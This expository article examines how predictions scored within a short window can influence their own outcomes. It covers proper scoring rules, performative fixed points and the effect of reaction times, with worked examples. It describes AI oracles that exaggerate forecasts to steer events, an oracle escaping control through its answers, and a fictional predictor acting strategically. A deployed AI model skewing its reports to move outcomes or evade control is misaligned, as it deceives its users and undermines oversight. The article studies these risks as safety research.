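# Can predictions influence their own outcomes when they are scored within a short time?

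## Predictions that can change their own score

People read predictions and act on them, so a prediction about people can change what it predicts. Economists and sociologists have argued about this since the 1920s. It is now also a problem in AI safety, where some researchers hope to keep powerful systems harmless by having them only make predictions and scoring each one soon after it appears.

Suppose a system that many investors trust predicts at noon that a company's shares, now trading at $100, will close that day at $103. Without a prediction, they would have closed near $100. Readers buy, which raises the price, and at four o'clock the shares close at $103. The operator compares the two numbers and records a perfect score. Had the system predicted $97, readers might have sold, and the score might have been just as good. These numbers are invented, but Rubi and Johannes describe a similar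 case in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, in which a highly trusted system's stock predictions come true whether they predict a rise or a fall.

The four hours between noon and the close are the *scoring window*, the time between the publication of a prediction or recommendation and the measurement of its outcome for the score. A *performative prediction* is one whose publication changes the probability of the outcome it predicts. It is *self-fulfilling* if publication makes that outcome more likely and *self-defeating* if publication makes it less likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give an everyday example of each in *Performative Prediction*. When a video platform's model predicts that a visitor will like a video, the platform displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click. When a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to it and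 the road fills up.

The share example shows *influence by report*, in which the outcome changes only through what other people or machines do after reading the prediction. In *influence by action*, someone who gains if the prediction comes true changes the outcome through a separate act. For example, the firm that runs the system might buy shares itself at 3:55 p.m. to bring the close up to $103. A ban on trading by the firm would prevent that purchase, but not influence by report.

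### What makes a prophecy self-fulfilling

King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, break the process into four elements. Someone treats the prediction as credible. Someone then uses it, for example by sending out a police patrol or just by forming an expectation. The system being predicted must be sensitive to that use, and the predicted outcome must come about because of it. This is slightly stricter than the usage above because the outcome must occur, not just become more likely.

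King and Mertens's main example is a school experiment published in 1968 by Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson, who told teachers that a test had identified the pupils who were about to "bloom". In fact, they had picked about 20 percent of the children at random. Eight months later, those children showed larger gains in IQ than their classmates, though later reviewers warned against overstating the size of such effects. King and Mertens distinguish two ways a teacher's expectation can work. The teacher may set harder exercises, so that the pupil learns more, or may simply mark the same work more generously, which changes the measurement but not the pupil. A predictor that is scored on its accuracy benefits equally from either kind of influence.

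A self-fulfilling prediction can also easily be mistaken for one that would have come true anyway. A pupil may succeed because of a teacher's encouragement, even if the pupil would have found some other motivation without it. King and Mertens still count that as self-fulfilling, because the prediction caused the success. They exclude the case of a pupil whose work is so good that the teacher's generosity has no effect on the outcome. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what would have happened without the prediction, which a record of hits and misses does not show.

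King and Mertens use a thought experiment to show why a prediction that came true can still be a problem. Police captains receive daily forecasts of crime hotspots, but a software bug that nobody knows about has made the forecasts essentially random. One captain sends extra officers to each predicted hotspot. The officers record more crime there than they otherwise would have, so the forecasts look good and the captain gets no warning of the bug. A second captain rotates different officers through the hotspots without changing their number, finds that the forecasts fail, and complains to the data scientists. A third keeps officers away from the hotspots to spare them stress. Little crime gets recorded there, so she too learns that something is wrong.

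This results from what King and Mertens call a process mistake, which is to treat something as independent of one's own activity when it is not. The mistake can compound. The captain's trust in the forecasts grows, and if the data scientists feed her arrest figures back into the model, the next forecasts will be distorted too. Checking predictions against outcomes is often the only quality control available, and it could not expose the problem, but a controlled comparison could do so if some districts received no forecasts.

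A recent experiment found the same pattern in people. In one of the studies in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 participants faced the same choice five times in a row, and after each round they learned what an AI had predicted, what they had chosen and what they had won. The choice came from Newcomb's problem, in which a player takes either one closed box or that box plus another containing a small guaranteed sum. The closed box holds a large prize only if the prediction was that the player would take it alone. When the AI predicted "both boxes" every time, the share of people taking one box fell over the rounds, so the AI's accuracy rose significantly even though its predictions stayed the same. The puzzle favours this effect, because a player who keeps finding the closed box empty has good reason to start taking both. When the AI predicted "one box"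 every time, its accuracy stayed roughly the same.

### The assumption behind honest scoring

The usual way to get honest probabilities from a forecaster is to use a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70 percent expects a worse score for saying 60 or 90 percent than for saying 70.

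In 1956, the computer scientist John McCarthy studied how to pay a forecaster so that he reports what he really believes. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled the set-up, in which a client pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he assigned and the weather that followed. Weather was a convenient choice because forecasts don't affect it. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, quote the 1956 paper's explicit assumption that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. They add that most later work on scoring rules assumes the same without saying so.

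The noon prediction breaks that condition. Once the report can move the outcome, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to be good at prediction: learning, which means fitting the world as it is, and steering, which means pushing the world towards a state that is easier to fit. An ordinary accuracy score rewards both and can't be used to distinguish them. Saying that a predictor has an incentive to influence the outcome means only that doing so would raise its expected score. Whether a particular system responds to the incentive depends on how its developers built and trained it.

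### A worry older than computers

King and Mertens trace the observation back to the logician John Venn, who noted in 1866 that publishing general statements about human conduct may influence that conduct. The economist Oskar Morgenstern turned it into an objection. Any economic forecast with enough authority and reach, he argued in 1928, would set off economic activity of its own, and this invalidated the forecast. In 1948 the sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy", for a false belief about a situation that prompts behaviour which then makes the belief true. Bank runs are the classic case: depositors who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money, and it fails. (King and Mertens drop the requirement that the belief start out false.)

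In two papers published in 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, replied to Morgenstern's pessimism. In an election, a published forecast may draw voters to the leader or to the underdog. They proved that if the outcome changes without jumps as the published number changes, at least one number will come true after it is published. Such a prediction is called a *fixed point*. Simon also saw that a pollster can always find a forecast that will come true without changing the winner. But there may be other forecasts that would also come true if published, and would make the candidate who would otherwise have won lose.

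Where the response does jump, there may be no accurate forecast. In a stylised example from Boeken and colleagues, officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half, and distancing reliably prevents the cases. A high forecast is therefore wrong because officials act on it, but without distancing many cases occur, so a low forecast is wrong too.

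Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the idea to machine learning only in 2020, in "Performative Prediction". *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that the term "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance does something instead of describing something, as when someone apologises by saying "I apologise". In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that an efficient method can always predict social events accurately, however the predictions influence the data, so Morgenstern was too pessimistic about accuracy. Perdomo also showed that these accurate predictions are often undesirable.

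### Oracles, and the hope placed in short horizons

The same problem came up in AI safety. An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the idea in 2012 as a way to use a very capable system without letting it act freely in the world. The weakness is that people act on the answers. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) names performative prediction as a risk of this approach, and gives the examples of inflation forecasts that change what consumers do and crime forecasts that change where police go. The problem may also arise only after training, if developers train a model entirely on historical data, which its answers cannot affect, and then deploy it where its answers can affect the outcomes.

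In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assumed the worst case, in which an arbitrarily intelligent oracle gets its highest reward by escaping human control and can do so through the content of its answers. One of their two designs hides the answer whenever the oracle will be rewarded. The other restricts the oracle to a short list of permitted answers. For this design, they call it crucial that the reward be episodic, meaning that the oracle maximises only the reward from its next output. An oracle that maximised reward over many questions could give a series of individually harmless answers that together led to its release.

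A *myopic predictor* is one whose objective counts only the score of the current question or episode. Rubi and Johannes argue that a system that maximised its total accuracy over all future questions would gain from steering the world towards a rapid stream of easy ones, and might give a worse answer today to do so. The main argument for short horizons is that a myopic predictor would gain nothing from that sacrifice. They conclude that myopia is quite likely necessary for a safe oracle, and perhaps close to sufficient.

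Myopia determines which scores count, but not when they are measured, which depends on the scoring window. A myopic predictor that answers a question about the year 2040 can still raise its one score by influencing events before then. The hope is that combining myopia with a short window leaves the predictor only a few hours to influence the outcome of one question, with nothing to gain afterward.

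Armstrong and O'Rourke's sample question for the restricted oracle is which company's stock will perform best over the next week. They concede that naming a stock could be self-fulfilling if investors bid up its price, and that influence would occur entirely within the episode. They write separately that the worst questions to ask such a system are those where it can make an unlikely outcome likely merely by naming it. A question about stocks could become one of these if enough investors trusted the oracle.

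Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) made these concerns widely known among AI safety researchers. It follows a forecasting machine whose makers want only accuracy from it. If it says that stocks will rise, they rise. One character suspects that the machine will favour bleak futures, because permanent oppression is easy to predict. The story also describes how a trader in a well-funded prediction market can bet on something improbable and then cause it, for instance by betting against a company and then ruining it. Finally, parts of the machine's network begin to act strategically, giving up a little accuracy for other ends while remaining useful enough for the learning process to keep them. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* discusses these themes alongside actual cases, some of them admittedly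 speculative, and Simon's argument about elections.

Researchers still disagree about which part of this problem to fix. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, focuses on how an oracle chooses among several answers that would all come true. He does not want to remove the influence itself, since people consult an oracle in order to be moved by its answer. Suppose a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, her investors will read the reply, and either 10 percent or 90 percent would become correct if announced. The oracle's choice between them would then affect her company's chances, and her question gives no basis for making it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) accepts that such choices will arise and assigns them to a separate program around the predictor, which must follow explicit criteria that people can audit.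 It also argues that the ability of predictions to influence outcomes does not by itself give a predictor hidden goals, provided that its training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers.

A short scoring window is cruder than either of these methods but much easier to apply. In the share example, nothing after four o'clock counts, so no plan for next year's market can improve today's score. Where people react slowly, a short window may also leave too little time for the prediction to affect the outcome. Boeken and colleagues mention Covid-19 forecasters who kept to short horizons because they expected new public health measures to have little effect on the figures so soon. Rubi and Johannes describe the hope that a short enough step leaves no opportunity to manipulate, even though the incentive remains. They were not optimistic about this approach, partly because it rules out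 every question that takes longer to settle.

Share buyers, however, can act within seconds. If $103 is more than the company is worth, other investors may sell, bringing the price back down within the week. Scoring the prediction at the close would then reward a push whose effect would be gone a week later. The question is whether a short window removes the incentive to influence the outcome, reduces it, or in some settings increases it.

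## Why a score for accuracy rewards influence

A short scoring window matters only if influencing the outcome can improve the predictor's score. For a yes/no question, a few lines of algebra give the size of that improvement.

### Two ways to gain points

The *quadratic score* is a proper scoring rule equivalent to the one that Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. Let p be the published probability of "yes". On one common scale, the forecaster earns 1 − 2(1 − p)² points if the event happens and 1 − 2p² points if it does not. A forecast of 80 percent therefore earns 0.92 points if the event happens and −0.28 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50 percent earns 0.50 either way. If the true chance of the event is q, the average works out to

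expected score = 1 − 2(p − q)² − 2q(1 − q).

The first deduction is for mismatch, and it disappears when the published probability equals the true one. The second is for uncertainty and depends only on the true probability. It is largest for a coin toss and zero when the outcome is certain. An honest forecaster averages 0.50 points on coin tosses, 0.68 on events with an 80 percent chance and 0.98 on events with a 99 percent chance.

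If the forecast cannot affect the event, the forecaster cannot change the deduction for uncertainty. The only way to gain points is to reduce the mismatch between the forecast and the event's probability, which means reporting honestly. If the forecast does affect the event, the forecaster can also gain points by making the outcome more certain.

A forecaster who publishes 80 percent is 1.20 points better off if the event happens than if it doesn't. In general, the difference is 4p − 2 points for a forecast of p, which is zero only when p is 50 percent. Any other forecast gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome, even if they had none before.

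Choosing a different proper scoring rule does not remove the stake. For any given forecast, the expected score plotted against the true chance is a straight line. An honest forecaster always gets the highest of these lines, which is what "proper" means. The upper edge of lines with different slopes curves upward, so honest forecasters must expect higher scores on some questions than on others, and a true chance between two others can never give the highest expected score of the three. A rule that gave every honest forecaster the same expected score would have to give dishonest forecasts that score too, so the reward for certainty is part of what makes a proper rule reward honesty.

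### The best forecast when readers respond

The *response function* f gives the true probability f(p) of the outcome once the prediction p has appeared. The simplest useful one is a straight line:

f(p) = p\* + α(p − p\*).

The fixed point p\* is the one forecast that is accurate once published. The slope α is the *sensitivity*, which is how much the true probability changes when the published one does. With α = 0.2, raising the forecast by 10 percentage points raises the true chance by 2. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) uses the same line and treats p\* as the chance the event would have had without influence from the forecast.

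Suppose a predictor considers raising its forecast slightly. If the forecast is already above the true chance, the deduction for mismatch grows at a rate of 4(p − f(p)). Meanwhile, the true chance rises by α for each unit of increase in the forecast, and each unit of true chance is worth the stake, 4p − 2. At the best forecast the two effects balance, so 4(p − f(p)) = α(4p − 2), or

p − f(p) = α(p − 1/2).

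The left side is the error in the published forecast. It is zero only if the sensitivity is zero or the forecast is exactly 50 percent. The equation holds when the best forecast is strictly between 0 and 100 percent. On a straight-line response, the best forecast is 0 or 100 percent once α reaches one half. The only exception is when p\* and α are both exactly one half, in which case every forecast scores the same.

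An invented crowdfunding campaign has an 80 percent chance of reaching its target by midnight, and people pledge more readily when a trusted forecast is high, with α = 0.2. An honest forecast of 80 percent has an expected score of 0.68. A forecast of 81 percent raises the true chance to 80.2 percent. The mismatch lowers the expected score by about 0.0001 points, but the deduction for uncertainty shrinks by 0.0024. The penalty for a small exaggeration is tiny because it grows with the square of the mismatch, while the benefit of greater certainty grows roughly in proportion to the exaggeration.

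Each further increase in the forecast adds less to the expected score, which peaks at a forecast of 90 percent, where the true chance is 82 percent. The predictor loses 0.0128 points because the forecast doesn't match the true chance, but gains 0.0248 because the outcome is less uncertain, for an expected score of 0.692. It has overstated the campaign's chances by 8 percentage points to raise them by 2. This forecast is the *performatively optimal prediction*, the one with the highest expected score after accounting for its own effect on the outcome.

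The table repeats the calculation for other sensitivities, with the fixed point still at 80 percent. An honest forecast scores 0.68 in every row.

| Sensitivity α | Best forecast | True chance once published | Error, in percentage points | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.680 |
| 0.1 | 83.8% | 80.4% | 3.4 | 0.682 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 82% | 8 | 0.692 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 86% | 14 | 0.720 |
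| 0.5 | 100% | 90% | 10 | 0.800 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 98% | 2 | 0.960 |

When sensitivity is about 0.29 or higher, the best forecast is certainty. The threshold is lower when the fixed point is closer to certainty. It is about 0.09 for a fixed point of 95 percent and 0.44 for one of 60 percent.

As sensitivity rises, the error grows and then shrinks. At α = 0.2, an operator with a long enough record would notice that forecasts of 90 percent come true only 82 percent of the time. At α = 0.9, forecasts of 100 percent come true 98 percent of the time, which looks excellent even though the predictor has raised the chance of success by 18 points. Calibration, the match between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies, is therefore a poor way to detect influence when the influence is strongest.

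If the response is self-defeating, α is negative and the predictor misreports in the opposite direction. With p\* = 0.80 and α = −0.2, the best forecast is about 76 percent, which leaves the true chance at about 81 percent. Chan models a similar case in which a confident forecast moves the probability back towards 50 percent, as when supporters of a sure winner stay at home on election day. The best forecast again understates the favourite's chances. Whether α is positive or negative, the predictor gives up some accuracy for a more certain result.

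### A bank run with three accurate forecasts

A straight line with a slope below 1 has only one fixed point. With several, a predictor can choose which outcome to make likely without ever publishing a false number. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank. Readers use the number to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the true probability of a run becomes

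f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so a forecast of 10, 60 or 90 percent would be accurate once published. On the scale used above, the expected score is 0.82 for a forecast of 10 or 90 percent and 0.52 for a forecast of 60 percent. The bank will probably survive after the 10 percent forecast and probably fail after the 90 percent forecast, but their expected scores are equal because the quadratic score depends on how certain the outcome is, not on which outcome it is. The 60 percent forecast is just as accurate, but its expected score is barely higher than the 0.50 that a forecast of 50 percent always gets.

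Forecasting that a run is certain has a higher expected score than any of the three. If the newspaper announces this, the true probability of a run is 1 − 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.946, and the expected score is 0.892. The best forecast at the low end is about 3.1 percent, which leaves the true probability at about 8.2 percent and has an expected score of about 0.844. A predictor that maximised its expected score would therefore announce that a run is certain and give the bank a 94.6 percent chance of one, even though an accurate forecast of 10 percent was available.

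The best forecast is at the high end because the true chance of a run responds more strongly to the forecast there. Near 90 percent, each point added to the forecast raises the true chance by 0.64 points, while near 10 percent, each point removed lowers it by only 0.40. The calculation does not include the bank's finances or the depositors' losses. A high forecast is also best if the quadratic score is replaced with the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The best forecast is then about a 97 percent chance of a run, and the true chance is about 94 percent.

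The 60 percent case is an example of a general result about strictly proper scoring rules, under which the honest forecast has a higher expected score than any other if forecasts cannot affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under any such rule, a fixed point that is a mixture of other fixed points always scores lower than at least one of them. So even a predictor that published only accurate forecasts would have a reason to choose among the most extreme ones.

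### Why accurate forecasts exist but don't win

The theorem from 1954 guarantees that at least one accurate forecast exists whenever the true probability responds to the published one without jumps. A graph of the true probability against the published one fits inside a square, and a forecast is accurate if the curve meets the diagonal there, where the two are equal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge, where the forecast is 0, and ends on or below it at the right edge, where the forecast is 100 percent. An unbroken curve must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe Simon's version as an impossible puzzle, which is to join the two edges with a pencil without lifting it, leaving the square or touching the diagonal.

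Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction could still come true. They concluded that the main difficulties in predicting social events lie in making a good private prediction. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that in most cases of self-defeating prediction, at least one correct public prediction exists in principle.

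Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model must know the whole response function to find the correct forecast, including how far suppliers will believe it. Each degree of belief gives a different correct number, so a forecaster might never discover which one applies. Palacio-Vera also distinguishes people who do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, from people who do the opposite, as when drivers avoid a road they expect to be crowded. If everyone imitates everyone else and believes the forecaster completely, a public forecast can come true even when the forecaster's private analysis is wrong.

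A statistically correct public prediction may also not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) shows this in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, even when the economy is otherwise well-behaved.

A predictor that maximises its score has no particular reason to publish an accurate forecast, even if one exists and the predictor knows what it is. The existence theorem is about whether a forecast matches the outcome that follows it, whereas the predictor picks the forecast that scores highest. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for every strictly proper rule, and every fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response function with that single fixed point under which some other forecast scores higher. Their proof starts with a world in which every forecast comes true exactly. Some other forecast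 must then score higher than the chosen one, because the score of an accurate forecast curves upward as a function of the forecast. The proof then shifts outcomes very slightly towards the chosen fixed point, so that only this forecast is accurate. The scores change very little, so the other forecast still scores higher.

When a forecast can influence the answer to a yes/no question, an accurate forecast strictly between 0 and 100 percent is almost never the one with the best expected score. For it to be the best, either the response function, which gives the event's probability for each forecast, must be flat at that point, or the forecaster must score the same whether or not the event happens, which under the quadratic score means a forecast of 50 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a smooth response function is drawn at random, under mild conditions on the draw, the probability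 that an accurate forecast in this range is optimal is zero. The result does not cover forecasts of 0 or 100 percent. For example, if forecasting a bank run with certainty guaranteed one, that forecast would be both accurate and optimal.

Requiring accuracy would not necessarily lead to good forecasts either. Perdomo proved that a predictor can pass every calibration test in a very broad class and still have the worst possible squared error and explain none of the variation in outcomes. The bank example is a mild version of this, since depositors learn little more from the accurate forecast of 60 percent than they would from a coin toss.

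### How large the error gets, and whether a better rule can fix it

Optimal forecasts are almost never exactly accurate, and their errors can be large enough to matter. For a yes/no question and any smooth proper rule, the error of the best forecast strictly between 0 and 1 equals the sensitivity times the forecaster's stake, divided by how sharply the rule penalizes small misreports at that point. Under the quadratic score, the error is α(p − 1/2), where α is the sensitivity and p is the forecast, so it is at most half the sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 0.2, the error can be at most 10 percentage points, and it reaches 8 in the campaign forecast above.

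Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general form of this bound for any number of outcomes. They also bound the distance between the best forecast and the fixed point, but only for sensitivities below 1. This second bound grows without limit as the sensitivity approaches 1, because almost any forecast is then nearly self-fulfilling. In their yes/no calculations, the bound on the error is exact for sensitivities up to one half, meaning that some fixed point produces an error of that size.

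The logarithmic score's largest possible error is about 0.22 times the sensitivity, less than half that of the quadratic score. In the campaign example, the best forecast under the logarithmic score is about 85.5 percent, and the true chance is about 81.1 percent. The logarithmic score also discourages false certainty, because the penalty is infinite if a forecaster calls something impossible and it happens. Developers already use this score widely, since the standard training loss for language models is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed.

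For two outcomes, a different scoring rule can bring the error close to zero. It makes the stake and the punishment grow together exponentially as the forecast rises, so that the ratio between them stays small everywhere. But accuracy then matters far more for some forecasts than for others. To keep the error within one percentage point at a sensitivity of 0.2, such a rule must punish a small misreport about 28 times as heavily near a probability of two thirds as near one half. At a sensitivity of 0.5, the factor is about 4,200.

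Oesterheld and colleagues call this rule impractical. Nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy on predictions near two thirds but only a few cents for accuracy on those near one half, and an AI system trained on such a rule might predict much worse in the range where the rewards are small. They also prove that every rule with a similarly strong guarantee has this defect, and that the disparity in rewards grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

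The repaired rule also does not determine which fixed point the predictor chooses. In the bank example, the best forecast is close to 90 percent under a sufficiently steep rule whose stakes grow with the forecast probability of a run, and close to 10 percent under the mirror-image rule. An operator could choose the mirror-image rule, but would then be using the scoring rule to save the bank and would have to know in advance which outcome was better.

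With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response function of a given sensitivity. A yes/no forecast can only move up or down a line. A forecast over three outcomes is a point in a triangle, and honest forecasters earn equal scores along curves in that triangle. For any given rule, Oesterheld and colleagues find a stretch of such a curve where the rule penalizes sideways misreports too weakly compared with the forecaster's stake. They then construct a response function that rewards such a misreport.

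The theorem rules out a perfect repair but leaves open whether some rule might be good enough in practice, because the unavoidable error it establishes for weak influence is only about 1.3 percent of the sensitivity. Boeken and colleagues reach the broader negative conclusion that classical proper scoring rules generally fail to single out correct forecasts. This holds even when the forecaster gives a separate probability for each possible reaction, which means the quantities being forecast no longer depend on the forecast.

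### What the simulation adds

Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random response functions for questions with five possible outcomes to estimate how large the error usually is, which worst-case theorems do not show. For each outcome, they randomly drew the true probabilities that would result if the predictor declared that outcome certain. Any other forecast produced an average of these five sets of probabilities, weighted by the probability it gave each outcome. They then searched for the forecast with the best expected quadratic score. The search exceeded its 120-second limit in 52 cases, leaving 948.

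The average error was 0.100, measured as the straight-line distance between the five published probabilities and the five true ones. Moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another produces an error of about that size. The median was 0.076, and a quarter of the cases exceeded 0.138. The best forecasts were also on average 0.152 away from the fixed point.

Larger errors correlated only loosely with stronger influence (0.31). Errors correlated somewhat more (0.41) with the fixed point's distance from an even spread over the five outcomes. This fits the algebra for yes/no questions, in which the stake grows as the forecast moves away from even odds.

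These results show that substantial errors can occur without a specially constructed response function. They do not show how common such errors are in real forecasting, because the model assumes how strongly forecasts influence outcomes. In most of these artificial worlds, declaring one outcome certain instead of another drastically changes the true probabilities, and few published forecasts have that much influence. The predictor also has the exact response function and uses it to calculate the best forecast, which a trained system might not do.

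The incentive would remain even if the predictor were unsure how readers will react. Its expected score depends only on the average response, so it can average over the possible reactions and apply the same calculation. Weak influence makes the problem small. If the sensitivity is 0.01, the quadratic score rewards an error of at most half a percentage point on a yes/no question. The sensitivity depends on how many people act on the forecast, how strongly they act, and how much of their reaction takes effect before the scoring window closes.

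## How the length of the scoring window changes the influence available

Some people see a forecast late, and others need time to act on it. Using a single number for sensitivity means assuming that all readers have reacted by the time of scoring. A shorter window cuts off part of their reaction, but it also leaves less time for unrelated events to move the outcome and for the reaction to wear off, both of which make influence easier.

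### Readers who react too late to count

Suppose a forecast would have a sensitivity of α∞ if its readers had unlimited time, and that in every minute the same fraction of those who have not yet reacted do so. At the end of a window of length T, the sensitivity is then

α(T) = α∞(1 − e^(−T/τ)).

Here τ is the audience's reaction time. After one reaction time, 63 percent of the eventual effect has occurred, and after three, 95 percent has. If the window is much shorter than τ, halving the window roughly halves the sensitivity.

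Suppose the sensitivity in the invented crowdfunding campaign eventually reaches 0.2. With unlimited time, the best forecast is still 90 percent and the true chance 82 percent. If readers take about an hour to react and the forecast appears 17 minutes before the midnight deadline, the sensitivity falls to about 0.05, the best forecast to about 81.7 percent and the true chance to about 80.1 percent.

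Cutting the sensitivity to a quarter of its earlier value therefore reduces the forecast's effect on the campaign from 2 percentage points to less than a tenth of a point. The effect shrinks this much because the predictor exaggerates less and each point of exaggeration moves fewer people. The reward for exaggerating shrinks just as fast, from 0.012 points of expected score to 0.0005.

If the readers are traders who react in ten seconds, the same 17 minutes are about a hundred reaction times, so the sensitivity is still 0.2 and the best forecast is still 90 percent. The window would have to be about three seconds long to reduce the sensitivity to 0.05.

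### Models and measurements of gradual response

Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the usual mathematical model of performative prediction assumes that people settle into new behaviour after a predictive model comes into use, but doesn't specify how long this takes. They suggest that traffic might take hours to settle after navigation services start recommending different routes, while loan applicants might take years to learn how best to respond to a bank's model.

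Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, give an example of a gradual response, in which people's behaviour in each round is a weighted average of their behaviour in the previous round and the behaviour that the current model would eventually produce. Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022) studied the same process in *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments*. One interpretation they give is that a fraction 1 − λ of the population becomes aware of the change in each round, where λ is the weight on the previous round. After n rounds, the old behaviour has weight λⁿ and the new behaviour has weight 1 − λⁿ. Setting λ = e^(−1/τ), with τ counted in rounds, gives the formula above, as long as the event's chance before publication equals the fixed point.

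Ray and colleagues also estimated λ from a San Francisco trial that adjusted street-parking prices to demand. The data show how slowly people can react to an announcement, although a price is a decision rather than a forecast. On one block of Beach Street, λ was about 0.959 per week in the early afternoon, which implies a reaction time of about 24 weeks. The city changed prices roughly every eight weeks, by which time only 28 percent of a change's eventual effect would have appeared.

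They describe neighbouring blocks as adjusting at similar rates, but small differences in λ compound over time. The estimates for two connected blocks of Folsom Street were 0.996 and 0.793, which imply that 3 percent and 84 percent of the effect, respectively, would appear within eight weeks. All these figures are rough, because the fitting method assumes that parking had settled by the last week before each price change, and a reaction time of 24 weeks contradicts that.

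A real audience probably contains both fast and slow readers. In another example, Brown and colleagues divide the population into groups, where the first group responds to the current model, the second to the previous model, and so on. Suppose that in the campaign, half of the eventual sensitivity comes from people who react in ten seconds and half from people who react in an hour. A 17-minute window then leaves a sensitivity of about 0.125, four fifths of it from the fast half, and the best forecast is about 85 percent. An average reaction time would be misleading here, because a small group of fast readers can preserve most of the incentive.

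When readers react slowly, their reactions to one forecast also affect events in later windows. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) allows for this by letting the data depend on every model deployed so far. Suppose a service publishes a forecast every 17 minutes, each about a new event of the same kind, and its readers take an hour to react. Under the weighted-average model, the forecasts with the best expected scores settle at about 82.0 percent and the true chance at 80.4 percent. This effect is still small, but it is about five times the effect of a single forecast, even though each score covers only one window.

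For the same reason, a short trial can badly underestimate influence. An operator who measured only the first 17 minutes of the campaign forecast's effect would find a sensitivity of 0.05, when the eventual figure is 0.2. In *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) describe a bank whose model favours applicants with more open credit lines. Applicants need time to open them, so the bank can't observe the model's long-term effect just after deploying it. Their method estimates how much people change in one step and how much of their earlier behaviour persists, then uses both estimates to calculate their eventual behaviour.

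### A small push decides more short windows

The campaign calculation used the same eventual sensitivity for every window. That is wrong for a question such as whether a price will end the window higher than it began, because the window's length also affects how far the price moves for other reasons.

In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) model each round's data as a mixture of a part that responds to the deployed model and a part that changes for unrelated reasons. A larger unrelated part weakens the feedback from the model to its own data. They find that when developers keep retraining a model on recent data, a large unrelated part lets retraining cope with stronger reactions to the model, but the best model becomes harder to track if that part changes quickly. They do not link the size of the unrelated part to the length of a scoring window, but the link is easy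 to work out for prices.

Assume that a price is equally likely to rise or fall, that its movements follow a normal distribution, and that movements at different times are independent. Assume also that its standard deviation over five minutes is 10 basis points, where a basis point is a hundredth of a percent. Someone now pushes the price up by 2 basis points, or 2 cents on a $100 share, and the push lasts until the close. It turns a fall into a rise only if the price would otherwise have finished less than 2 basis points below where it started. The probability of that is

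Φ(m/σ(T)) − 1/2,

where m is the push, σ(T) is the standard deviation over the window, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

Under these assumptions, the push changes the result in about 7.9 percent of five-minute windows, 4.6 percent of fifteen-minute windows and 0.5 percent of one-day windows. The standard deviation grows with the square root of time, so a window four times as long halves the effect of a small push. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) models traders who push a price to win a bet on it, and also finds that longer windows reduce their influence.

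The push helps an accuracy score less than it helps a bet. If a forecast caused the push and correctly stated the new chance of a rise, its expected score would exceed the 0.50 points for a coin toss by about 0.013 in a five-minute window, 0.004 in a fifteen-minute window and 0.00004 in a one-day window. This gain is proportional to the square of the shift in probability, so it is inversely proportional to the window's length. A trader holding a contract that pays $1 if the price rises would gain an average of 7.9 cents from the push in the five-minute window and about half a cent in the one-day window, before the cost of the push.

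The table shows how often a forecast would turn a fall into a rise within the window, given both the audience's reaction time and the unrelated price movement. It assumes that the forecast would eventually move the price by 2 basis points, that 2(1 − e^(−T/τ)) basis points of that movement would occur within the window, and that the unrelated movements are the same as before.

| Scoring window | Traders who react in ten seconds | Readers who react in an hour |
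|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 17.2% | 0.3% |
| 5 minutes | 7.9% | 0.6% |
| 15 minutes | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| 75 minutes | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 0.5% |

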